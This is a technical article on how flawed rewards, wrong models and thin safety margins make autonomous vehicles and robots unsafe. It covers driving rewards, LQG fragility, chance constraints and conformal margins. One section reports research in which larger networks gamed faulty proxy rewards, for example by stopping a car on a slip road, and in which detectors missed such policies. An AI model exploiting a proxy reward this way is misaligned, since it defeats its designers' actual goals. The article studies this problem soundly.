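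| Reward | Parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives | Kilometres per crash at which driving and parking score equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA paper, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | None, since crashing beats parking |
| Junction crossing, 2018 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, simple | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, complex | 0 | −4 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Sisask and colleagues, highest charge | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.40 |

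The smaller terms for comfort and lane keeping hardly change these results on a smooth drive. The three newer rewards give a parked car a higher value than a crashed one, but all tolerate more crashes than the strictest reward from the 2021 review. The figures depend on the assumed trip length and speed and, like those of Knox and colleagues, ignore discounting.

The crash rate that a reward would tolerate can differ from the rate at which the trained policy crashes. The simple reward of Distelzweig and colleagues would tolerate a crash on 40 per cent of trips. In 1,000 difficult traffic scenes, the policy trained with it caused a collision in 0.5 per cent when copies of itself drove the other cars. A crash forfeits the reward for arriving, and slow trips aren't penalised, so the policy gains little by taking risks. The rate was 4 per cent among rule-based cars, and 21.2 per cent among cars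 that replayed recorded human driving and could not react. The reward was the same each time, so it cannot alone explain the difference.

Distelzweig and colleagues also varied the collision penalty directly, using a policy that takes the reward's weights as an input. Cutting the fixed part of the penalty from 3 to 0.3 raised the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent. The part that depends on speed stayed the same, so the total penalty at 9 metres per second fell from 3.9 to 1.2. In the quay formula, a cut of that size would roughly triple the risk. The smaller effect here suggests that most of these crashes were misjudgements, which a higher penalty would not have prevented. Removing a penalty for coming within three seconds of hitting the car ahead raised the share almost as much, to 4.8 per cent.

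A reward can also seem to penalize danger too little because the designers handle safety elsewhere. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) gives a car up to 0.7 for every tenth of a second at its desired speed and subtracts 15, about two seconds' worth of driving, for hitting a pedestrian. On a ten-second trip, a car that hits a pedestrian halfway through scores at least 35 − 15 = 20, while a parked car scores nothing. But the full method sets a separate limit on risk, calculated from the probability and severity of possible collisions.

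Li and Okhrin measured what each part of their method contributes, using 75 scenes from real traffic. With the reward alone, the average risk to other road users was 0.398. Adding a risk penalty to the reward reduced it to 0.158. Penalizing only the car's own risk did nearly as well, at 0.164, probably because most collisions endanger both sides. The full method with its tightest limit reduced the risk to 0.071. Without a training technique that replays risky moments more often, the limit achieved only 0.165, no better than the penalty.

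The reward in *CaRL* (2025) comes only from route completion, and a collision ends the drive. Unless the designers add a penalty for collisions, an agent that crashes loses only the reward for the rest of the route, which is almost nothing near the destination. In favor of this simple reward, *CaRL* reports that it outperformed a more complex one once training used large batches of data.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

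A more capable agent may be better at finding a fault in its reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated settings: motorway traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards and trained neural networks of very different sizes on them. Larger networks obtained less true reward with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those five cases the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

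In one traffic task, the true reward depended on average journey time, but the proxy used average speed instead. Small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake. This raised the average speed, although the passengers in the stopped car made no progress.

The kind of fault seemed to matter. Four of the nine hand-written proxies measured the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm as the networks grew. The other five left something out, measured something different or covered only part of the road, and four of them did harm. Nine examples are too few to establish a rule. In Riverraid, a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly was harmless as the networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then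 fell. Larger networks could also help. With a proxy that rewarded survival and penalised shooting, they flew better and also scored more points in the game.

In most of the harmful cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even after training, so checking whether they usually agreed would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

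Later evidence is mixed. Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiments support the earlier evidence, since harder search on a flawed scorer lowered the true return. But Distelzweig and colleagues tracked their policies over 100 billion training steps and found no steady trend in collisions with rule-based cars, although the collision rate stayed about ten times as high as with familiar traffic. Pan and colleagues did not measure clearance, so the sudden drops they reported show how a faulty reward can fail but not how quickly a physical margin disappears.

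### Side effects that the goal never mentioned

Learned world models can make omissions from the reward more likely. When engineers write a model by hand for one task, they usually write the goal too and have to think about what the actions affect. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that the person setting a goal for a learned model may not know what the model can represent, and may expect the planner to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another human would.

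A learned model may still include a danger that the reward omits. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot truck whose only goal is to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil, and the trail blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The model includes which squares have oil on them and what the oil does, so a planner can predict the damage and clean a few squares on the way.

A planner needs a rule for deciding which side effects to avoid. One rule is to change as few facts about the world as possible. This requires no knowledge of what anyone wants, but it treats harmless changes like harmful ones. Another is to keep as many of the animals' possible goals achievable as it can, which requires a list of those goals. The planner can also ask people which changes are acceptable, though this takes up their time. Klassen and colleagues wrote a position paper that reports no new experiments,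 and researchers wrote the oil model by hand.

All the rules that rely on the model's predictions fail if the model has no variable for the danger. Klassen and colleagues therefore want models to learn more of an action's effects than the task requires. This conflicts with a lesson from Wang, Fan and Huang's grid, where the best learned model gave extra weight to events that mattered for the task. If nobody had listed oil as relevant, training with that weighting could leave it out of the model as well as the goal.

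## What happens when the cost and the model are both wrong?

The oil from the leaking truck could be missing from both the goal and the model. More often, both include the danger but get it somewhat wrong. For example, the designers set the penalty for a fall too low, and the model also underestimates how likely a fall is.

### A robot beside a drop

Here is an invented example, with figures that come from no published study. A robot has to pass a drop at a clearance of m metres. A wider path takes longer, so the trip takes 10 + 2m seconds. The robot's sideways position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of s metres, and the robot falls if its error towards the drop exceeds m. A fall costs C seconds. The planner minimises

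10 + 2m + C·Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(−m/s) is the chance of a fall. At the best clearance, a further millimetre would cost exactly as much time as it saved in expected falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives

2 = (C/s)·exp(−m²/2s²)/√(2π)

and therefore

m = s·√(2 ln(C/(2s·√(2π))))

With s = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the robot keeps 0.39 metres from the drop, or 3.9 standard deviations, and falls on about 0.005 per cent of trips. The table shows what happens if the designers set the cost of a fall at 100 seconds, if the true s is 0.2 while the planner assumes 0.1, and if both errors occur together. The average cost counts every fall at its true cost of 1,000 seconds.

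| What is wrong | Clearance | Chance of a fall | Relative to the first row | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 m | 0.005% | 1 | 10.8 s |
| Price of a fall | 0.33 m | 0.057% | 12 | 11.2 s |
| Position error | 0.39 m | 2.6% | 530 | 36.4 s |
| Both | 0.33 m | 5.2% | 1,070 | 62.5 s |

Setting C, the cost of a fall, ten times too low moves the robot only six centimetres closer to the drop, because the margin depends on C through the square root of a logarithm. Doubling the position error does far more harm, because the same 0.39-metre margin is then only 1.95 standard deviations, and errors large enough to cross it become hundreds of times more common. C would have to be 3.4 seconds, about 300 times too low, to do as much harm on its own.

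Together, the two errors multiply the risk by about 1,070, less than the product of their separate effects, about 6,200. The lower cost already brings the robot closer to the drop, where doubling the position error multiplies the risk by 91 instead of 530.

However, each error increases the number of falls that the other causes. Setting the cost too low causes one extra fall in about 1,900 trips when the model is right, and one in 38 when it is wrong. A team that checked the cost in an accurate simulator could easily conclude that it was good enough.

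Correcting only the cost of a fall would reduce the risk of falling from 5.2 to 2.6 per cent, while correcting only the model would reduce it to 0.12 per cent. With both corrected, the robot keeps 0.74 metres away and falls on 0.01 per cent of trips. Each trip then takes 0.7 seconds longer than it would at 0.39 metres. As in the quay example, raising the cost of a fall is a poor substitute for correcting the model, because a planner still using s = 0.1 would choose 0.74 metres only if that cost were set at about 500 billion seconds, or nearly 16,000 years.

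### When large errors are less rare

These results depend on the normal distribution, under which large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that the robot sometimes mistakes one landmark for another, and that its chance of falling is (s/m)² for any clearance greater than s. Here s is no longer a standard deviation, but it still sets the scale of the errors. The best clearance is now

m = (C·s²)^(1/3)

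With s = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the robot stays 2.15 metres from the drop and its risk of falling is 0.22 per cent. If the cost of a fall is wrongly set to 100, the robot moves to one metre from the drop and the risk is 4.6 times as high. If only s is wrong, and its true value is double the one the robot plans with, the risk is four times as high. Both errors together make it 18.6 times as high, or 4 per cent. The effects multiply exactly here because doubling s quadruples the risk at every clearance.

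The tenfold error in the price now matters slightly more than the doubled position error, whereas under the normal distribution it mattered far less. Which error to address first therefore depends on the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

The planner can also be wrong about the shape of the distribution, even when the cost and s are both right. If it assumes a normal distribution with s = 0.1, it keeps 0.39 metres away. If the risk of falling at a distance of m metres is really (0.1/m)², the robot falls on 6.6 per cent of trips, about 1,360 times the intended rate.

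### Too wide and too thin

Underestimating s loses far more time than overestimating it. Under the normal distribution, a planner that assumes s = 0.2 when the truth is 0.1 keeps more clearance than it needs and loses about 0.7 seconds per trip. The opposite mistake loses an average of 25 seconds per trip. Setting the penalty for a fall too low is also worse than setting it too high, but the difference is smaller. A penalty ten times too high loses 0.07 seconds per trip, and one ten times too low loses 0.39.

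Extra clearance adds time at a steady rate, while the risk climbs steeply as the clearance shrinks. The average hides how unevenly the loss is spread across trips. With the doubled position error, the robot completes 38 trips out of 39 safely and slightly faster than it should, and falls into the drop on the other one. If the robot can't be replaced, there are no later trips over which to average the loss.

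A wide margin has little downside here because there is open space on the other side. The downside would be greater in a corridor with a drop on each side, or on a course as crowded as Younger's.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

In the drop example, a larger penalty for failure at least makes the robot safer, but a larger penalty for straying from a target does not always improve safety. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) gives a famous counterexample, which shows that these regulators have no guaranteed margins.

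In a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, the system responds linearly, the cost grows with the square of the deviations and of the control effort, and the noise is normally distributed. Engineers can calculate the optimal controller for such a problem exactly. A Kalman filter estimates the state by combining the model's prediction with each new measurement, and a regulator multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers, called gains, to produce the command.

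If sensors measure the whole state, no filter is needed and the regulator is hard to destabilise. In *Editorial*, a short history of the field, Safonov and Fan (1997) credit a 1975 thesis by P. K. Wong with proving that such a system stays stable if the actuators have at least half their modelled strength. But controllers designed with LQG theory were disappointing in practice. In a simulation of moderately rough seas, one made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly. Safonov and Fan blame such failures on too little attention to stability margins, meaning how far the real system can differ from the model before small deviations start to grow.

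Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, which change at the rates

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

Here u is the command and w is a random disturbance. The only sensor measures x₁, with some noise. The cost is the average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so q is the price of deviations relative to effort. For simplicity, let q also be the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The filter and the regulator then have the same gain,

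G = 2 + √(4 + q)

Now let the actuators have k times their modelled strength, while the filter still assumes that k is 1. Doyle combined the system and the filter into one set of four equations. Deviations die out only if every coefficient of a certain polynomial is positive, and one of those coefficients is

1 − (k − 1)·G²

The system therefore becomes unstable once k reaches 1 + 1/G². If sensors measured both variables exactly, the regulator would be stable for every k above 2/G.

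| Price q | Gain G | With the filter, unstable if actuators are stronger than modelled by | With the full state measured, unstable if actuators fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 4.0 | 6.25% | 50% of modelled strength |
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.6% | 47% |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.67% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 0.09% | 6% |

As q rises, the margin widens with full measurement but disappears with the filter. The filter predicts the effect of each command from the modelled strength of the actuators. If the actuators are stronger than modelled, the filter treats the extra movement as a disturbance and corrects its estimate, using the gain G. The regulator then multiplies the resulting error by G again, which is roughly why G² appears in the limit. A low weight on effort and a high assumed disturbance both make the controller in this example more fragile, although Doyle observed that engineers had often regarded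 them as ways to make a controller less sensitive.

The counterexample is unusual, partly because its disturbance pushes both variables equally. If the disturbance entered only where the actuator acts, designing the filter for a very strong disturbance would restore most of the margin. The system is also unstable without control, although Doyle noted that stable systems can have vanishing margins too. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) construct a stable example in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* and show that the guarantee for full measurement does not carry over to controllers that act at discrete time steps, as digital ones do.

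Lee and colleagues then calculated how much data a learned controller needs. In their version of Doyle's system, one number, z, is both the price of control effort and the variance of the sensor noise. With N recorded runs, once N is large enough, even the best learning method has an excess cost proportional to at least

1/(N·z^1.5)

Making z a hundred times smaller therefore requires a thousand times as much data for the same excess cost, although the cost of the optimal controller levels off. This bound assumes that the learner uses the right kind of model. If the model's estimate of the actuator's effect is off by a fixed fraction e, the excess cost is proportional to e²/z^1.5, and more data does not remove it. The same model error therefore adds a thousand times as much excess cost when z is a hundred times smaller. A designer who gives effort too little weight in the cost may not notice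 a problem until the model is also wrong.

Learning a controller by trial and error, without a model, does not avoid the problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied a simple form of reinforcement learning to a discrete-time version of Doyle's example. The optimal controller was stable only while the actuators had between 98.02 and 100.07 per cent of their modelled strength. The learned controller's cost was 8.3 per cent higher than the optimum, and its stable range was only slightly wider, from 96.33 to 101.09 per cent.

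Adding more random disturbances during training seems an obvious remedy, but in this example it narrows the margin. Venkataraman and Seiler instead varied the strength of the actuators at random during training, by up to 40 per cent either way. The margin grew with the amount of variation, and so did the cost. The same method also widened the margin on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. (To save time, they calculated the expected rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, as a real learner would have to.)

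### How control engineers responded

Robust control, the field that grew out of these problems, includes model error in the design from the start. One of its main tools is H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in 1981. An H-infinity controller minimises the largest factor by which the system amplifies a signal at any frequency, whereas an LQG controller minimises average squared error under random noise. If that factor is T for the path through which model errors act, the system stays stable under any relative model error smaller than 1/T at every frequency, but some error of size 1/T makes it unstable.

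This protection lowers average performance somewhat. In *Robust and optimal control*, a brief history, Doyle (1996) acknowledges that the field compromised on performance to get a single measure that covered both noise and model error. Engineers later combined the two approaches by minimising average noise subject to a limit on T.

The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO is a recent example. Its mirrors need constant steering, but the steering adds noise that hides faint signals. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) calculated optimal LQG controllers for one of the alignment systems. They judged the controllers by phase margin, the extra lag a system can tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle. Engineers usually want at least 30 degrees, but the LQG controllers all had less than 10. MacMillan and McCuller rejected them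 because LIGO's equipment drifts, and a small change could make the system unstable.

Adding a limit on amplification raised the phase margin to about 45 degrees. Noise increased with the margin, but the new controllers still did better than the controller LIGO's engineers had tuned by hand. At the same phase margin, they could reduce the loss of detection range from steering noise by about a factor of ten. These figures come from a model fitted to measurements of the detector, not from running the new controllers on the detector itself.

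No design method can guarantee a wide margin for every system. In slides for a 2014 workshop, Doyle (2014), in *40 years of robust control*, uses the example of balancing a stick on a hand. If deviations grow at a rate p and the controller reacts after a delay of t seconds, then for every controller

T ≥ exp(p·t)

For a light stick of length l metres with its weight at the top, p is about √(9.8/l). With a delay of 0.3 seconds, T is at least 2.6 for a one-metre stick and 6.5 for a 25-centimetre one. No controller can therefore tolerate every model error of 39 per cent with the long stick, or of 15 per cent with the short one. Lengthening the stick or reacting faster would help more than improving the optimiser. Doyle's complaint about LQG is separate from this limit, because LQG can be fragile even when a more robust controller exists.

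### A forest designed for known sparks

Doyle later studied a similar kind of fragility with Carlson, using a simple model of a forest. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes the model, in which trees stand on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands at random, more often in some areas than in others, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The designer chooses where to leave gaps to maximize the average number of surviving trees. Good designs divide the forest into patches separated by firebreaks, with small patches where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. Even a simple method that adds one tree at a time keeps over 90 per cent of the grid covered with unburnt trees.

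Such a forest copes well with the sparks it was designed for, but a single tree growing in a firebreak lets a fire through to the next patch. If the sparks start landing evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones. Carlson and Doyle call this combination highly optimized tolerance. They suggest that power grids and computer networks share it, but say the model does not realistically represent any particular system.

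Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out how large the patches should be. In a two-dimensional forest, the best area of a patch is proportional to

(chance of a spark)^(−2/3)

Where the designer's map shows sparks to be a thousand times rarer, the patches are therefore a hundred times larger. If the map is wrong and sparks are just as common there as elsewhere, each fire there burns a hundred times as much forest as a fire in one of the smaller patches.

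Newman and colleagues object that the forest's design is flawed even if the map and the firebreaks are perfect. Maximising the average number of surviving trees treats one fire that burns everything as no worse than a hundred fires that each burn one per cent. The resulting design has disastrous fires far more often than most people would accept, much as a gambler who bets to maximise average return eventually goes broke.

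Newman and colleagues therefore changed the goal to give large losses extra weight. On a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with strong risk aversion, while the chance of losing the whole forest fell to zero. The largest patches also became smaller. They conjecture, but did not test, that this would limit the damage from a gap in a firebreak or a wrong map. They add that risk aversion could reduce yield considerably more in other models.

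The theory's account of real disasters is also uncertain. Both highly optimized tolerance and a rival theory, self-organized criticality, predict that very large failures are more common than a normal distribution would suggest. In the rival theory, such failures arise from the system's own dynamics without any design. According to a review, *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), the two theories differ mainly in how they explain large, possibly catastrophic events. Newman and colleagues found that the optimised forest does not match the sizes of real forest fires. When the minimum fire size counted is raised 100-fold, fires become 1,000 times rarer in their solution but only about ten times rarer in the data on real fires.

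## How wide should a margin be when errors have known odds?

In the drop example, the best clearance depended on the spread of the robot's position errors. Designers who have measured that spread can calculate a margin from it. Many robots in everyday use instead have a fixed buffer whose width somebody chose by trial and error.

### A fixed buffer

Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package for mobile robots, creates the buffer by inflating obstacles on its map. According to Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters*, the robot's centre may never come closer to an obstacle than the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the robot. Beyond that distance, the planner adds a cost that decays exponentially, out to a default radius of 55 centimetres. At the default rate, the cost falls by 63 per cent every 10 centimetres. Nav2's *Tuning Guide* says many users don't realise that the inflation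 layer can do more than put a thin band around the walls. *TurtleBot4 Navigation Tuning Result*, a forum post about a small robot, reports that using a radius of 1.25 metres instead of 0.35 and a slower decay kept paths farther from walls, but navigation could still fail in narrow areas.

Karlsson and colleagues noted that a fixed buffer can close a narrow passage. A strict 30-centimetre buffer on each side keeps a robot 40 centimetres wide out of an 80-centimetre doorway. The same buffer is too thin when the robot moves fast. If the brakes take a quarter of a second to respond, a robot moving at one metre per second covers 25 centimetres before it starts to slow, and a robot moving at three metres per second covers 75 centimetres.

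### From a failure rate to a clearance

A chance constraint sets the width from the odds of an error. With the normally distributed errors of the drop example, a clearance of m metres leaves a Φ(−m/s) chance of a fall, where s is the standard deviation. Keeping that chance below a limit δ requires

m ≥ z·s

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability δ. For a limit of 1 per cent, z is 2.33, so a robot with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres has to keep 23 centimetres away. Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, apply this formula to every wall at every step. Once the planner has moved each wall inwards by its own m, it can search as if nothing were random.

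The spread changes along the path. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and nothing corrects it, the standard deviation after 100 steps is √100 = 10 centimetres. If the controller removes a fifth of the accumulated deviation at every step, the standard deviation never exceeds 1.7 centimetres, and the 1 per cent margin at step 100 shrinks from 23 centimetres to 4.

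With a probability limit, designers also don't have to put a number on how bad a failure would be. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives the example of an underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor. It is hard to say how much scientific discovery would justify losing the vehicle. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) adds that no penalty, however large, guarantees a particular failure rate. The planner in that paper allows separate limits for different failures. In one example, an air passenger accepts a 1 per cent chance of missing a scenic stop or the destination, but only a 0.0001 per cent chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

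### One limit for the whole path

An operator usually wants to limit the chance of losing the vehicle on the whole mission. A limit of 1 per cent at each of 100 steps doesn't achieve this, because with independent errors the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Boole's inequality gives a safe way to divide the limit:

chance of any failure ≤ sum of the chances at each step

Splitting a 1 per cent risk evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.01 per cent for each step, which requires a margin of 3.72 standard deviations instead of 2.33. The robot above now has to keep 37 centimetres away.

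The extra clearance needed depends on how the errors at different steps are related. If they are independent, the true risk for the path is 0.995 per cent, so the split adds almost no unnecessary clearance. If the robot carries the same error along the whole path, it fails either at every step or at none. The true risk is then 0.01 per cent, and a margin of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough.

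Planners can also divide the limit into too many shares. A robot is clear of a four-sided obstacle if it is on the safe side of any one face, so the planner needs only one share per obstacle and step, not one per face, as Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021) prove in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*. With ten steps, five such obstacles and a total limit of 5 per cent, this reduces the margin from 3.48 to 3.09 standard deviations.

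### Spending the allowance at the corners

An even split gives steps far from any wall the same risk allowance as steps close to one. Ono and Williams compare the alternative, risk allocation, to a good racing driver. The driver passes close to the wall at a corner because this saves time, but keeps well away from it on the straight, where going close would save none.

Their algorithm starts by splitting the allowed risk evenly among the steps, then plans a path. At steps where the path doesn't touch its tightened limit, the algorithm lowers the allowance towards the risk the path actually runs there. It then divides the freed allowance among the steps where the path does touch its limit, and plans again. The cost never rises from one round to the next, because the previous path is still permitted, but the algorithm may stop short of the best split.

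Ono and Williams tested this in simulation with real depth data from Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to stay as close to the seafloor as possible for 100 seconds, with at most a 5 per cent chance of hitting it.

| Planner | Average altitude | Chance of hitting the seafloor | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal bound on the errors | 99.3 m | below 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Risk allocation | 55.2 m | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
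| Optimising against 20 random samples | 51.1 m | 8.5% | 481 s |

The sampling planner broke the limit and took longer to compute the plan than the vehicle would have taken to carry it out. The ellipsoidal bound is more cautious than an even split with Boole's inequality, so the table overstates the benefit of allocation alone. Suppose only ten of 100 steps pass a corner, and each is allowed a 0.09 per cent risk out of a total of 1 per cent. The clearance needed at the corner falls from 37 centimetres under an even split to 31. The other 90 steps then need 42 centimetres, which has no drawback in open space.

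Ono and Williams proved that choosing the split is a convex problem for linear systems with normally distributed errors, a convex cost and a total limit of at most 50 per cent. Obstacles complicate this because the planner must also decide which side of each one to pass. In *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011) handle that choice with branch and bound, a search that discards groups of options that provably cannot beat the best path found so far.

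Risk allocation also removes slack that could have covered a mistake in the model. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a robot has a 3.1 per cent chance of failing at each corner step with the even split and a 5.9 per cent chance with the better allocation.

### More feedback where clearance is expensive

A planner can also reduce the errors themselves. In *Robustified Time-optimal Point-to-point Motion Planning and Control under Uncertainty* (Zhang and Swevers, 2025), the planner chooses both the path and the feedback gains, which set how strongly the robot corrects a deviation. It predicts the resulting spread of deviations and keeps three standard deviations from every limit, which corresponds to a 0.13 per cent risk of crossing each limit at each step. Stronger feedback narrows the margin around obstacles but requires the robot to hold more speed and steering in reserve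 for corrections. Foehn and colleagues had to choose a similar reserve of thrust by hand.

In the study's simulation, a wheeled robot drove 2.6 metres around an elliptical obstacle. The planner shrank the margin as the robot passed along the obstacle's edge, where clearance added the most time. The trip took 5.22 seconds with repeated replanning and 5.20 seconds with a single plan made in advance. Computing the single plan took 2.1 seconds, while each replan finished within the 0.6 seconds of motion already planned.

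This is one simulated task with normally distributed noise of known size. Zhang and Swevers don't report a success rate or compare their planner with one that keeps no margin, so we don't know how much time the margins add.

### How bad the failures are

A limit on the probability of failure doesn't account for how bad each failure is. Suppose two routes each go wrong on 1 per cent of trips, so both satisfy a 1 per cent limit. On one, the robot scrapes a wall and loses 50 seconds, while on the other it falls into the canal and loses 2,000 seconds.

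Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst share α of cases. For the worst 1 per cent of trips it is 50 seconds on one route and 2,000 on the other, and for the worst 5 per cent it is 10 and 400. Planners usually calculate it as

CVaR = minimum over c of [ c + E[max(loss − c, 0)]/α ]

The best c is the loss exceeded in only the worst fraction α of cases. The second term adds the average amount by which losses in those cases exceed c.

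Designers can also apply CVaR to distances, by requiring the clearance from the edge to be at least the average of the worst 1 per cent of position errors. With normal errors, this takes 2.67 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a 1 per cent limit on the chance of crossing the edge. With the heavy-tailed errors from the drop example, where the chance of exceeding m is (s/m)², it takes 20·s, compared with 10·s. CVaR adds more clearance for heavy-tailed errors because the errors beyond the limit are larger on average.

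When designers apply conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, they again have to decide how large a loss each failure counts as. CVaR is also hard to estimate, since only ten of 1,000 recorded trips fall in the worst 1 per cent. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out that when a planner also allows for uncertainty about the distribution, the size of the CVaR problem grows in proportion to the number of samples. They consider this prohibitive at the sample sizes that tight guarantees need, so they limit the probability of collision instead.

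### What it costs not to know the distribution

So far, most of the margins have relied on the normal distribution. If designers know only the mean and variance of the errors, Cantelli's inequality gives the best possible bound:

chance that the error exceeds k standard deviations ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted risk δ gives k = √((1 − δ)/δ).

| Permitted risk | Standard deviations needed, normal errors | Standard deviations needed, any errors with the same mean and variance |
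|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 100 |

For a robot with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a limit of 0.1 per cent, the clearance rises from 31 centimetres to 3.16 metres. The distribution that requires this much clearance is unusual, with an error of a few millimetres away from the edge in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 3.16 metres towards it in the remaining one. A robot that occasionally mistakes one landmark for another can have errors somewhat like this. If designers also know that the distribution has a single peak, 21 standard deviations, or 2.1 metres, are enough.

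Risk allocation matters far more here than with normal errors. Splitting a 1 per cent risk evenly over 100 steps requires a margin of 100 standard deviations at the corner, while the allocation from the earlier example requires 33.

Even designers who know that the errors are normal usually have to estimate their mean and variance. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour show that a planner that treats the estimated mean as exact exceeds its risk limit half the time, however much data it has, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The excess is often small. With 100 samples, the estimated mean is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to raise a 1 per cent risk to about 1.3 per cent.

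The remedy adds a margin for estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate. In a simulation with two uncertain walls and a 5 per cent limit on the chance of an unsafe position, a planner given the true mean and variance reached unsafe positions in about 4.8 per cent of cases. With estimates from 1,259 samples and the extra margin, the rate was between 1 and 2 per cent. A planner that instead kept clear of every sampled wall had a rate between 0 and 1 per cent, but it stopped farther from its target and had to satisfy 25,292 constraints instead of 132.

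### Learning the shape of the errors

Gracia and colleagues narrow the gap between the two columns of the table by learning the error distribution from recorded runs. Because the recorded distribution may not be exactly right, their planner considers the set of all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of it at every time step. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The sequence of these sets over time is called an ambiguity tube.

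To find the worst case for a planned position, the planner takes the recorded errors that end nearest an obstacle and moves them into it until it has used up the permitted distance. If that distance is 1 millimetre and every recorded error ends at least 100 millimetres from the obstacle, the planner can move at most 1 per cent of the probability into the obstacle. More data shrink the permitted distance, so the planner can go closer to obstacles.

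This check is accurate but slow, so the planner first runs a quicker one. It draws a single circle around most of the errors at each step and tests whether the circle touches an obstacle. If it does, the planner uses what it has learned from experience to decide whether the slow check is worth running. Gracia and colleagues compared this planner with two older ones that use only the mean and variance. The table shows how often each planner found a path within five minutes, in 100 simulated runs per setting.

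| Setting | Older planners | Ambiguity tube | Average planning time with the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles, normal errors | 13% and 25% | 81% | 15 s |
| Random obstacles, other errors | 3% and 9% | 76% | 14 s |
| Passage 0.3 units wide, normal errors | 0% and 0% | 100% | 24 s |
| Passage 0.5 units wide, other errors | 0% and 0% | 100% | 28 s |
| Passage 0.3 units wide, other errors | 0% and 0% | 33% | 91 s |

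In more open surroundings, the older planners nearly always found a path, and the simpler one took about a hundredth of a second. The tube planner also nearly always found one but took several seconds, although it was as fast as the older planner when it used only the quick check. When Gracia and colleagues simulated the paths their planners had found, 99 to 100 per cent of the runs succeeded.

The guarantee requires linear dynamics, or dynamics that feedback can make linear, and disturbances that are independent and follow the same distribution at every step. Designers must also know the largest possible disturbance. The risk limit, apparently 1 per cent in these tests, applies to each step rather than to the whole path, so the total risk over a long path could be much higher.

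The experiments used 100 million recorded runs. At ten seconds per run, one robot would need about 32 years to collect them. In practice, that many runs would have to come from a simulator. The guarantee would then describe the simulator's errors instead of the robot's.

### Margins from ranked errors

Conformal prediction needs much less data. Suppose engineers record 999 runs, note the largest position error in each and sort these errors by size. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places in the ranking. Only ten of those places lie above the 990th recorded error, so a margin of that size covers the next run with a probability of at least 99 per cent. In general, the margin for n runs and a permitted risk δ is the recorded error with rank

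(n + 1)·(1 − δ), rounded up

This holds for any error distribution. Because each run contributes its largest error, the limit covers the whole path and does not have to be split among its steps. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 runs, and with exactly 999 the margin equals the largest error recorded.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses such a threshold for robots whose dynamics are not known exactly. It measures the discrepancy between a simple model and the real system and tightens the planner's constraints accordingly. A plan that satisfies the tightened constraints in the simple model also satisfies the original probability limit on the real system.

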